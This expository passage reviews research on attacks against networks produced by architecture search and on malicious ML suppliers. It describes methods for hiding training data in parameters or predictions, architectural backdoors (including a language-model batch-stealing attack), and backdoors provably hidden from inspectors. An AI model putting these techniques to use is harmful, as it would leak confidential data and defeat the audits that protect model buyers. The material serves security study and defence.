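When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations, discards the learned parameters and trains the chosen network from scratch. The user therefore gets a fully trained network, but DARTS chose its layout based on partly trained ones.

### Five attacks on networks from ten search methods

Pang and colleagues compared ten search methods with seven well-known hand-designed networks, including ResNet and DenseNet. One of the ten, Random, drew a layout at random. They trained every network the same way on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet32 (small images in 60 classes). On CIFAR10, the searched networks were between 96.7% and 97.2% accurate and the hand-designed ones between 95.1% and 96.8%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would probably have picked a searched network.

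The *Artifact Appendix* that accompanies the study's code gives the average differences to expect on CIFAR10.

| Attack | Measure | Searched networks compared with hand-designed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Success rate | About 10 points higher |
| Poisoning | Accuracy lost | About 5 points apart (the direction is discussed below) |
| Backdoor | Success rate | About 2 points higher |
| Functionality stealing | Mismatch between copy and original | About 0.3 lower, so the copies were closer |
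| Label-only membership inference | AUC | About 0.04 higher |

The evasion attack was projected gradient descent, which uses the network's own gradient against it. The attacker picks a wrong class, calculates how the loss for that class depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

new image = clip(old image − 2/255 × sign of the gradient).

The "clip" keeps each pixel within 8/255 of its original value, about 3% of the brightness range, so a person would hardly notice the change. For each of 1,000 test images, Pang and colleagues tried an easy target, the class the network ranked second most likely, and a hard one, the class it ranked least likely. On CIFAR10, the attack succeeded against searched networks more than 90% of the time with the easy target and more than 75% with the hard one.

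The attacks were short, taking at most three steps for the easy target and seven for the hard one. Part of the difference may be that searched networks fail after fewer steps, and a longer attack might fool the hand-designed ones as well. When Pang and colleagues allowed larger changes to the pixels, success against both groups rose towards 100% and the gap closed. A hospital choosing between two image models would gain little protection from the hand-designed one if an attacker could run a few more steps.

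The same altered images also tended to work against many searched networks. In a harder test that allowed smaller changes, more than 300 of the 1,000 images led to successful attacks on seven searched networks, compared with fewer than ten for seven hand-designed ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the study had ten searched networks and only seven hand-designed ones, but the large contrast suggests that the searched networks share a weakness. An attack that used only queries gave similar results, especially with the hard targets, so an attacker doesn't need the network's parameters.

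To test poisoning, the researchers gave random labels to up to 40% of the training images. With 20% of the labels wrong on CIFAR100, searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than hand-designed ones. The *Artifact Appendix* lists a "lower accuracy drop" for searched networks on CIFAR10, which would reverse the finding. The code's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, repeats the phrase. It is probably a slip, because the study argues at length for the opposite. Careless labelling could corrupt 20% of a training set, but few attackers could, so this result may matter more for messy data than for sabotage.

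In the backdoor test, the attacker designed a faint patch of three by three pixels that strongly activated two chosen neurons near the network's output, and altered the network so that any image with the patch went to a chosen class. This worked almost every time on most of the searched networks trained on CIFAR10, and cost them less than three points of accuracy on ordinary images. With a difference of only about two points, though, hand-designed networks were nearly as easy to attack. An organisation that worries about backdoors should care much more about who has had access to the model than about how its layout came about. (A malicious supplier could also use the search itself to plant a backdoor, as the next section explains.)

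Functionality stealing gave a less consistent result. The attacker sent 8,000 queries to a network and trained a copy on the answers. Pang and colleagues measured the mismatch between the copy and the original with cross-entropy, which is lower when their probabilities are closer. When the copy was a DenseNet, the mismatch was 1.05 and 1.12 for two searched networks, and 1.25 and 1.51 for two hand-designed ones. When the copy was a ResNet, all four scores were between 1.26 and 1.29. How easily an attacker can copy a searched network seems to depend partly on the copy's architecture.

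The last attack was label-only membership inference, in which the attacker sees the predicted class but no probabilities. The attacker estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. Training tends to push the training images away from this boundary, so a large distance suggests that the image was in the training set. (The study describes training images as closer to the boundary, apparently by mistake.) To estimate the distance, the HopSkipJump algorithm starts from an altered image that gets a different prediction and moves it back towards the original until the prediction is about to flip. It then uses more queries to find which direction along the boundary leads closer to the original, moves that way, and repeats the process.

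Pang and colleagues ran this attack on 2,000 images, half of them from the training set. On CIFAR100, the average AUC was more than 0.05 higher for searched networks than for hand-designed ones, which scored close to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Later work casts some doubt on these measurements. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), the usual untargeted version of HopSkipJump fails to find the best boundary point for more than half of the images. Earlier label-only attacks needed about 6,000 queries, but *OSLO*, by Peng, Roh and colleagues, achieved higher precision with a single query. Hiding the probabilities therefore protects a supplier less than it did in 2021.

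### Why a fast search might choose weak networks

Pang and colleagues attribute all five results to a shortcut in the search, which judges candidates before they have finished training. This tends to select the networks that learn fastest at the start. Networks that learn quickly usually have two properties that can each help an attacker.

One property that makes a network easier both to train and to attack is a smooth loss. If the loss changes gradually as the parameters change, the gradient keeps pointing in a useful direction and training can take large steps. The researchers argue mathematically that, under certain conditions, a loss that is smooth with respect to the parameters is also smooth with respect to the input image. An evasion attack follows the gradient across the image much as training follows it across the parameters, so it benefits from the same smoothness. A smooth loss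 also makes a network easier to copy, because a simpler function takes fewer queries to imitate.

The other property is low gradient variance, which means that different batches of training images give almost the same gradient, so a small sample estimates it well. This also helps an attacker who has to estimate a gradient from queries. In the membership attack, a more accurate gradient and a smoother boundary help HopSkipJump measure distances. This part of the explanation does not depend on how much the network has memorised, and it would not apply to an attacker who can see probabilities and does not need to measure distances.

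For poisoning, Pang and colleagues rely on a theorem about training by gradient descent. With T steps of equal size a, it gives

expected excess loss ≤ (D² + σ²Ta²) / (T(2a − La²)).

D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones nearby, σ² is the gradient variance, and L is smaller when the loss is smoother. If σ² or L is low, the limit is low, so training should fit the data closely, including the wrong labels in a poisoned dataset. However, the theorem sets only an upper limit on the training loss, so it can't show how much accuracy the network will lose on new images.

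The evidence for the general explanation is suggestive. Before training, the searched networks had gradient variance more than 100 times lower than the hand-designed ones, and maps of the loss around DARTS and another searched network were visibly flatter than those around ResNet and DenseNet. Random, a random draw from the same kind of layouts, also behaved differently from the other searched networks in the backdoor and membership tests. This points to the selection process. But the searched networks' variance grew during training, while that of the hand-designed ones barely changed. The difference was therefore widest before training, whereas evasion, stealing and membership inference target a finished network.

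The networks that learn quickly also have similar structures. Their cells tend to be shallow and wide, with the longest path through a cell having on average fewer than three connections. They use many skip connections, which let gradients flow easily. But skip connections can't be the whole problem, since ResNet and DenseNet, two of the more robust hand-designed networks, also use them heavily.

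### Repairs that helped against some attacks

To test these ideas, Pang and colleagues modified a DARTS network by lengthening the longest path through the cell from two connections to five and by replacing the skip connections with convolutions. The table gives the results on CIFAR10.

| Network | Evasion, easy target | Evasion, hard target | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to backdoor | Membership AUC |
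|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points | 0.562 |
| Deeper cell | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points | 0.527 |

Each change helped, and combining them helped more. They also made the network harder to copy, mostly because of the extra depth. But an attacker could still fool the repaired network about two-thirds of the time with the hard target.

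Poisoning did more damage to the deeper networks, which lost about seven points more accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, according to the *Artifact Appendix*. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper networks struggle to fit both the correct labels and the wrong ones. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that searched networks suffer from poisoning because they fit the data too easily. If poisoning can hurt networks that fit the data easily and networks that fit it with difficulty, ease of training doesn't predict the effect of poisoning very well.

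The experiment also doesn't test the main claim, that judging candidates early makes the resulting networks more vulnerable. According to the *Artifact Appendix*, the researchers made the repaired networks by running a script that rewired a finished DARTS cell. They proposed a more direct test, in which the search would take five training steps instead of one before judging each candidate, but the published comparison uses the rewired cells. It therefore supports the view that depth and skip connections affect vulnerability, whatever the effect of early judgement. DARTS also partly guards against early judgement, because Liu and colleagues ran the search four times and chose among the four cells only after training each one from scratch for a while.

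### The dispute over membership inference

Huang and colleagues expected searched networks to leak less information because earlier research had found that they generalise well, and a small overfitting gap usually means less leakage. They compared networks found by ten search methods with ten hand-designed networks on four image datasets: CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 (another set of everyday objects) and CelebA (photographs of faces).

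They also tested five attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The weakest saw only predicted classes. The other four had black-box or white-box access, plus either a separate dataset for training a shadow model or part of the real training data. Searched networks tended to leak less than hand-designed ones in all five settings. When the attacker had black-box access and a shadow model on CIFAR10, nine of the ten searched networks leaked less than every hand-designed one. On the face photographs, the strongest attack reached an AUC of at most 0.707 against any searched network and at least 0.712 against every hand-designed one. There were exceptions, such as on STL10, where one version of DARTS seemed to leak more than VGG, a simple hand-designed network.

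Label-only attacks gave the same pattern as the others, so the type of attack can't explain the conflict with Pang and colleagues' results. Huang and colleagues say that a line in the earlier study's released code selected images with very high confidence scores, although the study had described its sample as random. If they are right, the study's members and non-members were not typical of the datasets they came from.

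Such a filter could make a leaky network look safe. A network misclassifies very few of its training images, so the easiest non-members to recognise are the ones it misclassifies. If the sample contains only images that the network classifies confidently, most of these mistakes are missing. The remaining members and non-members look alike to an attacker, and the AUC drops towards 0.5.

The earlier study's numbers partly support the charge. Its hand-designed networks were 74% to 81% accurate on unseen CIFAR100 images. It doesn't report their accuracy on training images, but after 600 passes over the data it was probably close to 100%, which would mean an overfitting gap of at least 19 points. With that gap, the formula in the first section implies that the crude attacker described there would be right about 60% of the time. A more sophisticated attack should do at least as well, so an AUC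 near 0.5 is suspiciously low. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* reports that a DenseNet with 83% test accuracy on CIFAR100 was 99.98% accurate on its training images, and that an attack on it had a balanced accuracy of 67%.

However, a biased sample would not by itself explain why the searched networks scored higher. The criticism also rests on one line of code, and nobody has shown how changing that line affects the results. If the criticism is right, it probably applies to the repair experiment too, since that used the same settings. The fall in AUC from 0.562 to 0.527 would then be unreliable, but the evasion and backdoor results would still hold.

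Huang and colleagues' study has a different weakness. Their results table lists each network's accuracy on unseen images and its overfitting gap, which add up to its accuracy on the training images. Here are some of the CIFAR10 results.

| Network | Origin | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Overfitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | Search | 66% | 63% | 3 points |
| DARTS-V1 | Search | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
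| DrNAS | Search | 100% | 78% | 22 points |
| SDARTS | Search | 100% | 76% | 24 points |
| VGG | Hand | 100% | 78% | 22 points |
| DenseNet | Hand | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| ResNet | Hand | 100% | 66% | 34 points |

Five of the ten searched networks reached only 66% to 80% accuracy on their training data, while all ten hand-designed networks reached about 100%. A network that hasn't learned its training images can't reveal much about them, so part of the searched networks' apparent advantage may come from unfinished learning. Huang and colleagues do not draw this inference; they note only that most of the networks reached a training accuracy of about 100%. According to the technical-report version of *On the Privacy Risks of Cell-Based NAS Architectures*, all five underfitted networks came from methods that searched a smaller and simpler set of cells than DARTS originally used, which may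 explain the underfitting.

Underfitting can't fully explain why the searched networks leaked less. Nine of the ten leaked less than every hand-designed network, so those nine must include at least four of the five that did fit their data. But the overfitting gaps of those that fit were between 19 and 24 points, about the same as VGG's, so they probably leaked only slightly less than the hand-designed networks that leaked least.

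The two studies also tested very different models. Huang and colleagues split each dataset into four, which left 15,000 CIFAR10 images for training, and trained their networks for 100 passes. The networks were 54% to 81% accurate, compared with 95% to 97% in the earlier study. A supplier would be unlikely to sell a CIFAR10 classifier that was wrong a third of the time. Huang and colleagues apparently didn't use data augmentation in the main comparison, because they tested it later as a defence. Rahmani and colleagues found that augmentation can remove most of the leakage.

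Huang and colleagues have the better case on membership inference. They tested more kinds of attack, drew members and non-members that matched the original data, and found the pattern on all four datasets. Their results are good evidence against the claim that searched networks generally leak more, but weaker evidence that they leak less once a competent supplier has trained them.

### Differences between one searched network and another

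A network's particular layout may matter more than its origin. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues took the most accurate 5% (2,678 networks) of a public collection of 53,558 different searched networks for CIFAR10, and attacked each one with white-box access and part of the training data. The attacks' AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88. Choosing among these networks by accuracy could easily lead to one of the more vulnerable ones, and none was close to safe against an attacker this strong.

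They then compared about 300 of the leakiest networks with about 300 of the least leaky. The leaky ones had more convolutions in their reduction cells, while the others had far more average pooling, which blurs fine detail. Using these patterns, the researchers changed up to four connections in the reduction cells of ten networks. The average AUC fell only a little, from 0.814 to 0.786, and the overfitting gap shrank by about one point. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.6%.

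Layout alone is also a poor guide to leakage. To avoid attacking every variant, Huang and colleagues trained several models to predict a network's AUC from its design. The best explained only 13% of the variation. They chose the model that ranked networks best, but its ranking had a correlation of just 0.38 with the true order. For a network that handles sensitive images, running the attack itself would be much safer, and this took about two hours per cell in their tests.

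Despite their disagreements, the two studies reached similar findings on design. Huang and colleagues found that networks with more cells leaked less and that wider cells leaked more, and Pang and colleagues found that a deeper cell reduced the membership AUC. Both also associate a flat loss with easier attacks. A supplier who wants to reduce leakage could reasonably limit cell width and add depth, but should then check what happens when some of the labels are wrong.

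### Searching for networks that resist evasion

The evidence that searched networks are easier to attack is stronger for evasion. Pang and colleagues note that *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020) independently reached the same conclusion, and the sampling dispute concerns only membership inference. The obvious response is to include resistance to attack among the search's objectives.

Most attempts combine the search with adversarial training, in which the software attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), an early example, trains one large network that contains all the candidates. At each step, it picks a smaller network from the large one and trains it on altered images. Before scoring a candidate, it trains the candidate a little more on its own, because the shared parameters have to suit every candidate.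 This extra training greatly improved the scores, which fits Pang and colleagues' suspicion that a search can misjudge candidates it hasn't finished training.

Many later methods build on DARTS. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, describes one that penalises a network for giving different outputs on ordinary and attacked images, and another that penalises layouts whose outputs could change sharply after a small change in the input. A network that resists one attack may fail against another, so a third method scores each candidate with a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack, while others test several attacks or strengths of attack. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a search called MORAS that weighs accuracy against resistance to multiple attacks.

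*NERO-Net* (2026) points out that studies of robust search often rely on adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the architecture. Its method leaves adversarial training out of the search and scores each network on its accuracy before and after an attack. *HERCULES* mentions a recent standard benchmark of adversarially trained networks. The benchmark should make comparisons fairer, because researchers can measure different architectures under the same training.

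Adversarial training can also follow an ordinary search, but the results vary. When Pang and colleagues applied it to their finished networks, DARTS was about as accurate and robust as the hand-designed networks, while DrNAS, another searched network, was less accurate and less robust. Resistance to one attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Huang and colleagues report that *When NAS Meets Robustness* found that extra convolutions on certain connections helped against evasion, but the networks that leaked the most about their training data in Huang and colleagues' own work were those with more convolutions. A search that optimised only for resistance to evasion might choose a network that leaks more.

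### Whether this affects AutoML products in 2026

The attack results date from 2021 and 2022, and both studies used small images and research code. Pang and colleagues mention Microsoft's, Google's and IBM's AutoML products as reasons for concern but didn't attack any of them. DARTS is still a standard example in research. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), for instance, uses it to explain how a search can tune layouts by gradient descent. It isn't clear how many commercial products use this kind of search, and its popularity among researchers is weak evidence that it has reached customers.

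The results matter most to buyers of image models, such as a clinic that wants a classifier for skin photographs. Its staff would see the accuracy, and perhaps the network's name, but not how long the search trained each candidate before judging it. They could ask the supplier for the accuracy on training images, which would reveal any large overfitting gap, and for the results of an evasion test with many more than seven steps. A supplier can run both checks as easily on a hand-designed network as on a searched one.

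## Pipelines whose supplier is the attacker

The studies in the previous section looked for weaknesses that architecture search might create by accident, but a dishonest supplier could also create one deliberately. Suppliers write the training code, and often choose the model's architecture and generate the random numbers used in training. A data holder without expertise usually checks only whether the finished model is accurate.

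A hospital that wants to train a model on confidential scans without letting the supplier see them can run the supplier's code in a sealed environment that has no internet connection and erases everything except the model when training ends. If the model does well on scans the hospital held back, the hospital may publish it or let outsiders query it. Algorithmia, an online marketplace for algorithms, offered something similar in 2017. It could cut a developer's program off from the internet, and it advised customers worried about leaks to use only programs restricted in this way. But the model still leaves the sealed environment, and the supplier's code determines what the model contains.

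### Hiding training data in the parameters

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that a supplier in this position can use the model to smuggle data out. Three of their four methods hide the data in the parameters, so the supplier needs a copy of the finished model to retrieve it.

The simplest method hides training data in the least significant bits of the model's parameters. A computer typically stores a parameter as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the size (as a power of two) and 23 for the digits. The last digits hardly affect the predictions. The malicious code trains a normal model, compresses and encrypts some of the training data, and writes the result over the last bits of each parameter. Overwriting the last 16 bits of a parameter of 0.5, for example, raises it to at most 0.504.

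A model with a million parameters and 16 spare bits in each can hold 16 million bits, or 2 MB. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 3,072 bytes, so the model has room for about 650 uncompressed images. It could instead hold the whole spreadsheet of the clinic in the first section, with 100 bytes for each of the 20,000 appointments. A simple model of the same spreadsheet with only 50 parameters would be much safer, because it could hide just 100 bytes.

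In one test, Song and colleagues used a model with 2.6 million parameters that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They overwrote 22 of the 32 bits in each parameter, which made room for 57 million bits, enough to store 70% of the training set of roughly 10,000 documents in compressed form. The model's accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points, and anyone with the model file and the encryption key could recover the stored documents perfectly.

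Another method shapes the parameters during training by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss − λ × |correlation between the parameters and the secret values|.

The secret values might be the pixel brightnesses of some training images. Training then pushes a parameter up where its pixel is bright and down where it is dark, and a larger λ makes the match closer. To recover the images, the supplier treats the lowest parameter as black, the highest as white and the rest as shades of grey. Each parameter holds one pixel, so a network with 460,000 parameters could store 455 small images from CIFAR10. The copies were rough, with pixels off by an average of 30 brightness levels out of 255 at the stronger setting, which also lowered the network's accuracy by 1.8 points.

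The supplier can also store data in the signs of the parameters, with a positive parameter standing for 1 and a negative one for 0. The code writes each secret bit as s = +1 or −1 and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ / number of parameters) × sum of max(0, −θ × s), where θ is the parameter.

If the secret bit requires a positive parameter, a value of −0.3 adds 0.3 to the sum and a value of 0.3 adds nothing. A pixel with 256 possible levels needs eight parameters, so this method stores only an eighth as many images, but they can be much sharper. In a network that classified photographs of faces by gender, the average error was 0.15 levels per pixel, and the network's accuracy did not fall.

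The extra terms in both methods resemble regularisation, so even someone who read the code might take them for an ordinary precaution against overfitting.

### Leaking data through predictions alone

Song and colleagues' last method works even if the supplier can only query the model and see the predicted class. The malicious code adds synthetic examples to the training data and stores the secret in their labels. This looks like ordinary data augmentation, and the training algorithm does not change.

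Suppose a pixel in a confidential photograph has a brightness of 183. The code rounds it to one of 16 levels, here level 11, or 1011 in binary. It then generates four meaningless images and labels them 1, 0, 1 and 1. For a gender classifier, 1 might mean "female" and 0 "male". The network has enough spare capacity to memorise these labels while it learns its real task. Later, the supplier generates the same four images, queries the network with them and reads the pixel's level from the answers. Images that were black except for one pixel worked very well.

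The researchers tried this on a gender classifier trained on about 57,000 photographs of faces. Each 50-by-50 photograph took 10,000 synthetic images to encode, so 170,000 of them stored 17 faces. Pixel values were off by 11 levels on average, but the faces were recognisable. The classifier's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%, which few data holders would find suspicious. Models with more classes leak data faster because each prediction can carry several bits. The newsgroup model leaked four bits per query, and 33,000 synthetic documents encoded the first 100 words of 79 real ones.

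Accuracy fell more on some tasks. A network that had to recognise 530 people lost 2.6 points of accuracy when it stored 22 images and 3.7 points when it stored 44. The method also needs many queries, so stealing those 17 faces through an interface limited to 1,000 queries a day would take almost six months.

A model with a small overfitting gap can still leak data in this way. The models that Shokri and colleagues attacked were badly overfitted, but Song and colleagues' gender classifier was more than 98% accurate on its real training photographs and 97% accurate on new ones. The usual comparison of training and test accuracy would therefore have suggested that it was safe.

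### What a data holder could check

Replacing the last bits of every parameter with random noise destroys anything hidden there. This should not hurt the model's performance, since the attack works only if performance doesn't depend on those bits. The other two methods that hide data in parameters change the parameters' distribution, which in an honestly trained network looks like a bell curve centred on zero. Song and colleagues point out that to spot the change, a data holder would need to know what is normal for that type of network. The synthetic examples do not visibly change the distribution.

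Their main advice is to demand to see the training code and understand it. This is sensible for a company with specialists, but the clinic's manager couldn't do it, and many suppliers keep their code secret. A log of how many rows reached the training algorithm might be a simpler way to catch the synthetic examples. The gender classifier trained on four times as many images as the data holder supplied, so such a log would have revealed the attack. The platform would have to produce the log, because a dishonest supplier could falsify its own.

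Automation doesn't cause this risk, since a specialist who builds a model by hand with someone else's library is also exposed to it. But the specialist is more likely to notice an odd loss term or an unexpectedly long training run.

An honest supplier can also deliver a compromised pipeline if one of its own suppliers is malicious. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for the software that runs the training calculations. The add-on records the settings of the training run, such as the learning rate and batch size, and hides them in the model's parameters or in the model's replies to particular questions. They recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried. A competitor might want these settings because they can take weeks of computing to find. None of the five malware scanners tested flagged the add-on.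 Digitally signing software packages would not stop the attack, because a signature shows who published a package but not what it does to a model.

### Searching for a layout that is easy to exploit

A cautious data holder could throw away the supplier's parameters and train the same network again with trusted code. This would remove anything hidden in the parameters but keep the architecture. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether an architecture alone could carry a weakness in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*. Their attack, EVAS, uses architecture search to find networks that are easy to exploit. The attacker publishes the architecture, and the victim trains it on clean data.

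Many backdoors use the same trigger for every image, such as a small patch in one corner. EVAS uses a second neural network, the trigger generator, to make a different one for each image. Given an image x, the generator produces a pattern p and a mask m, and combines them:

triggered image = x × (1 − m) + p × m.

The pattern replaces the image where the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged where the mask is 0. The generator learns to make triggers that make the model assign images to a class the attacker chooses.

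To test a layout directly, the attacker would have to train a network and then a generator to attack it, and repeat this for every candidate. EVAS uses a shortcut that needs no training. It gives the network random parameters and calculates how sensitive its outputs are to each parameter of the generator. These sensitivities make up a matrix, the neural tangent kernel, whose eigenvalues indicate how fast the generator would correct different patterns of error. The layout's score is

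κ = largest eigenvalue / smallest eigenvalue.

If the eigenvalues range from 1 to 100, κ is 100, and some errors would take about 100 times as long to correct as others. If they range from 5 to 10, κ is 2, and all the errors would shrink at similar speeds. A low score therefore suggests that a generator could quickly learn to fool the network. Pang and colleagues tested this on 900 random layouts and found that those with low scores were easier to attack. The score was only weakly related to accuracy.

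The search starts with a pool of random layouts. At each step it takes a sample from the pool, picks the layout with the lowest score, changes one operation at random and replaces the oldest layout with the new version. Each layout has six connections with five possible operations each, which gives 15,625 (5⁶) possible layouts. The researchers ran the search using CIFAR10 and compared one layout it found with ResNet18, a standard hand-designed network.

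| Dataset | Test | Attack success, EVAS | Attack success, ResNet18 | Accuracy, EVAS | Accuracy, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Original network | 81.5% | 59.7% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR10 | Retrained from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR100 | Original network | 61.0% | 53.5% | 71.5% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR100 | Retrained from scratch | 49.5% | 44.4% | 71.5% | 78.5% |

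The researchers kept the same generator but retrained the network from new random parameters. The attack still worked on most CIFAR10 images, so retraining does not reliably stop it.

However, the attack also fooled ResNet18, which nobody had tampered with, 60% of the time. In the original test, the generator had been trained to fool one particular finished network, which is close to ordinary evasion. Only the difference in the attack's success rate between the two networks can be attributed to the searched layout. After retraining, this difference was 33 points on CIFAR10 but 5 on CIFAR100. The researchers also tested two random layouts, and the attack succeeded against one of them 45% of the time after retraining on CIFAR10. Compared with that layout instead of ResNet18, the difference on CIFAR10 would be 20 points.

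The layout was also seven points less accurate than ResNet18 on CIFAR100, so a data holder who compared the two would have rejected it. A dishonest supplier might avoid this rejection with a pipeline that chose the layout automatically and never showed the alternatives.

It isn't clear why some layouts are easier to exploit. Pang and colleagues varied the size of the convolutions on five connections, which gave 32 networks with accuracies between 92% and 95%. The attack's success rate ranged from 48% to 87%. They suspected that certain combinations act as shortcuts for recognising triggers, but did not show this.

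They also tested three defences. Neural Cleanse looks for a class that a very small change can send any image to, and flags the model if that class's anomaly score is above 2. EVAS scored between 0.6 and 0.9. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. Its AUC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Both defences assume that one trigger works on every image, so any attack that uses a different trigger for each image might have escaped them.

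Fine-Pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then trains the network a little more, had mixed results. It reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 73% on CIFAR10, but from 56% to 33% on a set of small ImageNet images, where it also lowered accuracy by about six points. Pang and colleagues describe its effect on EVAS as limited and smaller than on ResNet18, but this was true only for CIFAR100.

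The attack becomes much stronger if the supplier can also slip some data into a later round of training. When 0.01% of the images in that round carried triggers, the attack's success rate could reach 100%.

### Building a trigger detector into a layout

An attacker can also design a malicious layout by hand. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, added a connection that carries the original image straight to a late layer of the network. Fixed operations along this connection check the image for a small black-and-white checkerboard. These operations have no parameters to learn, so retraining doesn't affect them.

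For each patch of three by three pixels, the detector calculates one value that is high if the patch contains white and another that is high if it contains black, then multiplies them. Suppose brightness runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the detector averages (eˣ − 1)¹⁰ over the patch to find white pixels and (e⁻ˣ − 1)¹⁰ to find black ones. In an all-white patch, the averages are about 224 and 0.01, and the product is about 2. In a checkerboard with five white pixels and four black ones, the averages are about 125 and 100, and the product is more than 12,000. This product enters the late layer and ruins the prediction.

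In a standard network trained on CIFAR10, the checkerboard cut accuracy from 80% to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The researchers then retrained the network from scratch on photographs of faces, and the checkerboard still reduced its accuracy by a factor of eight. The same retraining completely removed two backdoors that relied on parameters. With the checkerboard, though, the attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the retrained network would give, because that depended on parameters the attacker had never seen.

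Someone who examines the layout can also detect the backdoor by its extra connection. However, Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that layouts from an automated search are often too complicated to check this way, and the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) agrees. Automation adds to the risk in this respect, because a strange connection is easier to miss among hundreds that no person chose.

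*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) extends architectural backdoors to arbitrary triggers. *ShadowLogic* (2025) places the hidden logic in the file that a user exports to run a language model elsewhere, and cites earlier work in which such backdoors survived further training and the removal of neurons.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's layout can be used to attack other users of the same service. Services often process requests from several people as one batch to save computing time. The researchers altered a language model's layout so that a prompt beginning with a secret command would make the model copy another user's reply to the attacker, or replace it with one the attacker wanted.

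They also wrote a program that traces how data flows through a layout and can prove that no user's input affects another user's output. Such a proof is better than a scan for known attacks, but it rules out only leaks between users in a batch. The program would not detect the checkerboard backdoor, which affects only the person who submits the image.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

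A skilled inspector might find an extra connection or a strange distribution of parameters. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no inspector could find some backdoors in a reasonable time. In their example, a bank hires a supplier to build a model that approves or rejects loans. The supplier then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves their loans.

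Their definition compares two ways of training. The honest method returns an ordinary model. The dishonest one returns a model and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn any input into a very similar one that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test gives almost the same results for both models:

|P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the honest model)| ≈ 0.

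An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. With unlimited time, an inspector could simply try every possible key. The definition comes in two strengths. Black-box undetectability covers inspectors who can only query the model, while white-box undetectability also covers those who have all its parameters and training data. (These terms usually describe the attacker's access, but here they describe the inspector's.)

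The black-box construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, it is practically impossible to produce a valid signature, even after seeing many examples. The supplier adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as the message and another part as a possible signature. In a photograph, the signature might be hidden in slight changes to the shades of some pixels. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, the model works normally.

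Such a model would be as accurate as the original, and the hospital could test it on a million scans without coming across a valid signature by chance. An outsider who saw some of the altered images couldn't make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. In practice, an input also needs enough unimportant detail to hold a signature, typically hundreds of bits long. A photograph has enough, but the clinic's four columns of appointment data do not.

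Anyone who has the model's file can see the signature checker, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) say in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that an inspector would easily discover it.

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues used a simpler type of model, random Fourier features. It picks a class from the sign of

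w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The numbers in g and b are random, and training sets only the weights w. A dishonest supplier picks a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the total, which reverses the model's answer.

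The supplier can follow the agreed training method exactly, on exactly the right data, and cheat only when generating random numbers. To someone without the key, the numbers in g look ordinary. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies. The researchers built a similar backdoor for a neural network with one hidden layer. Its security relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points that someone has secretly connected to each other in a large random network.

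### How far the proof reaches

The white-box result covers two simple kinds of model with random, untrained first layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The result doesn't show that a supplier can hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in an ordinary deep network. They did not establish whether these backdoors would survive further training. They also note that the key is easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

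A more serious objection is that this backdoor may give the supplier no special power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, outsiders without the key can fool the model more effectively than the supplier can with it. The loan applicants would then have no reason to pay for the backdoor, even though it would still be undetectable.

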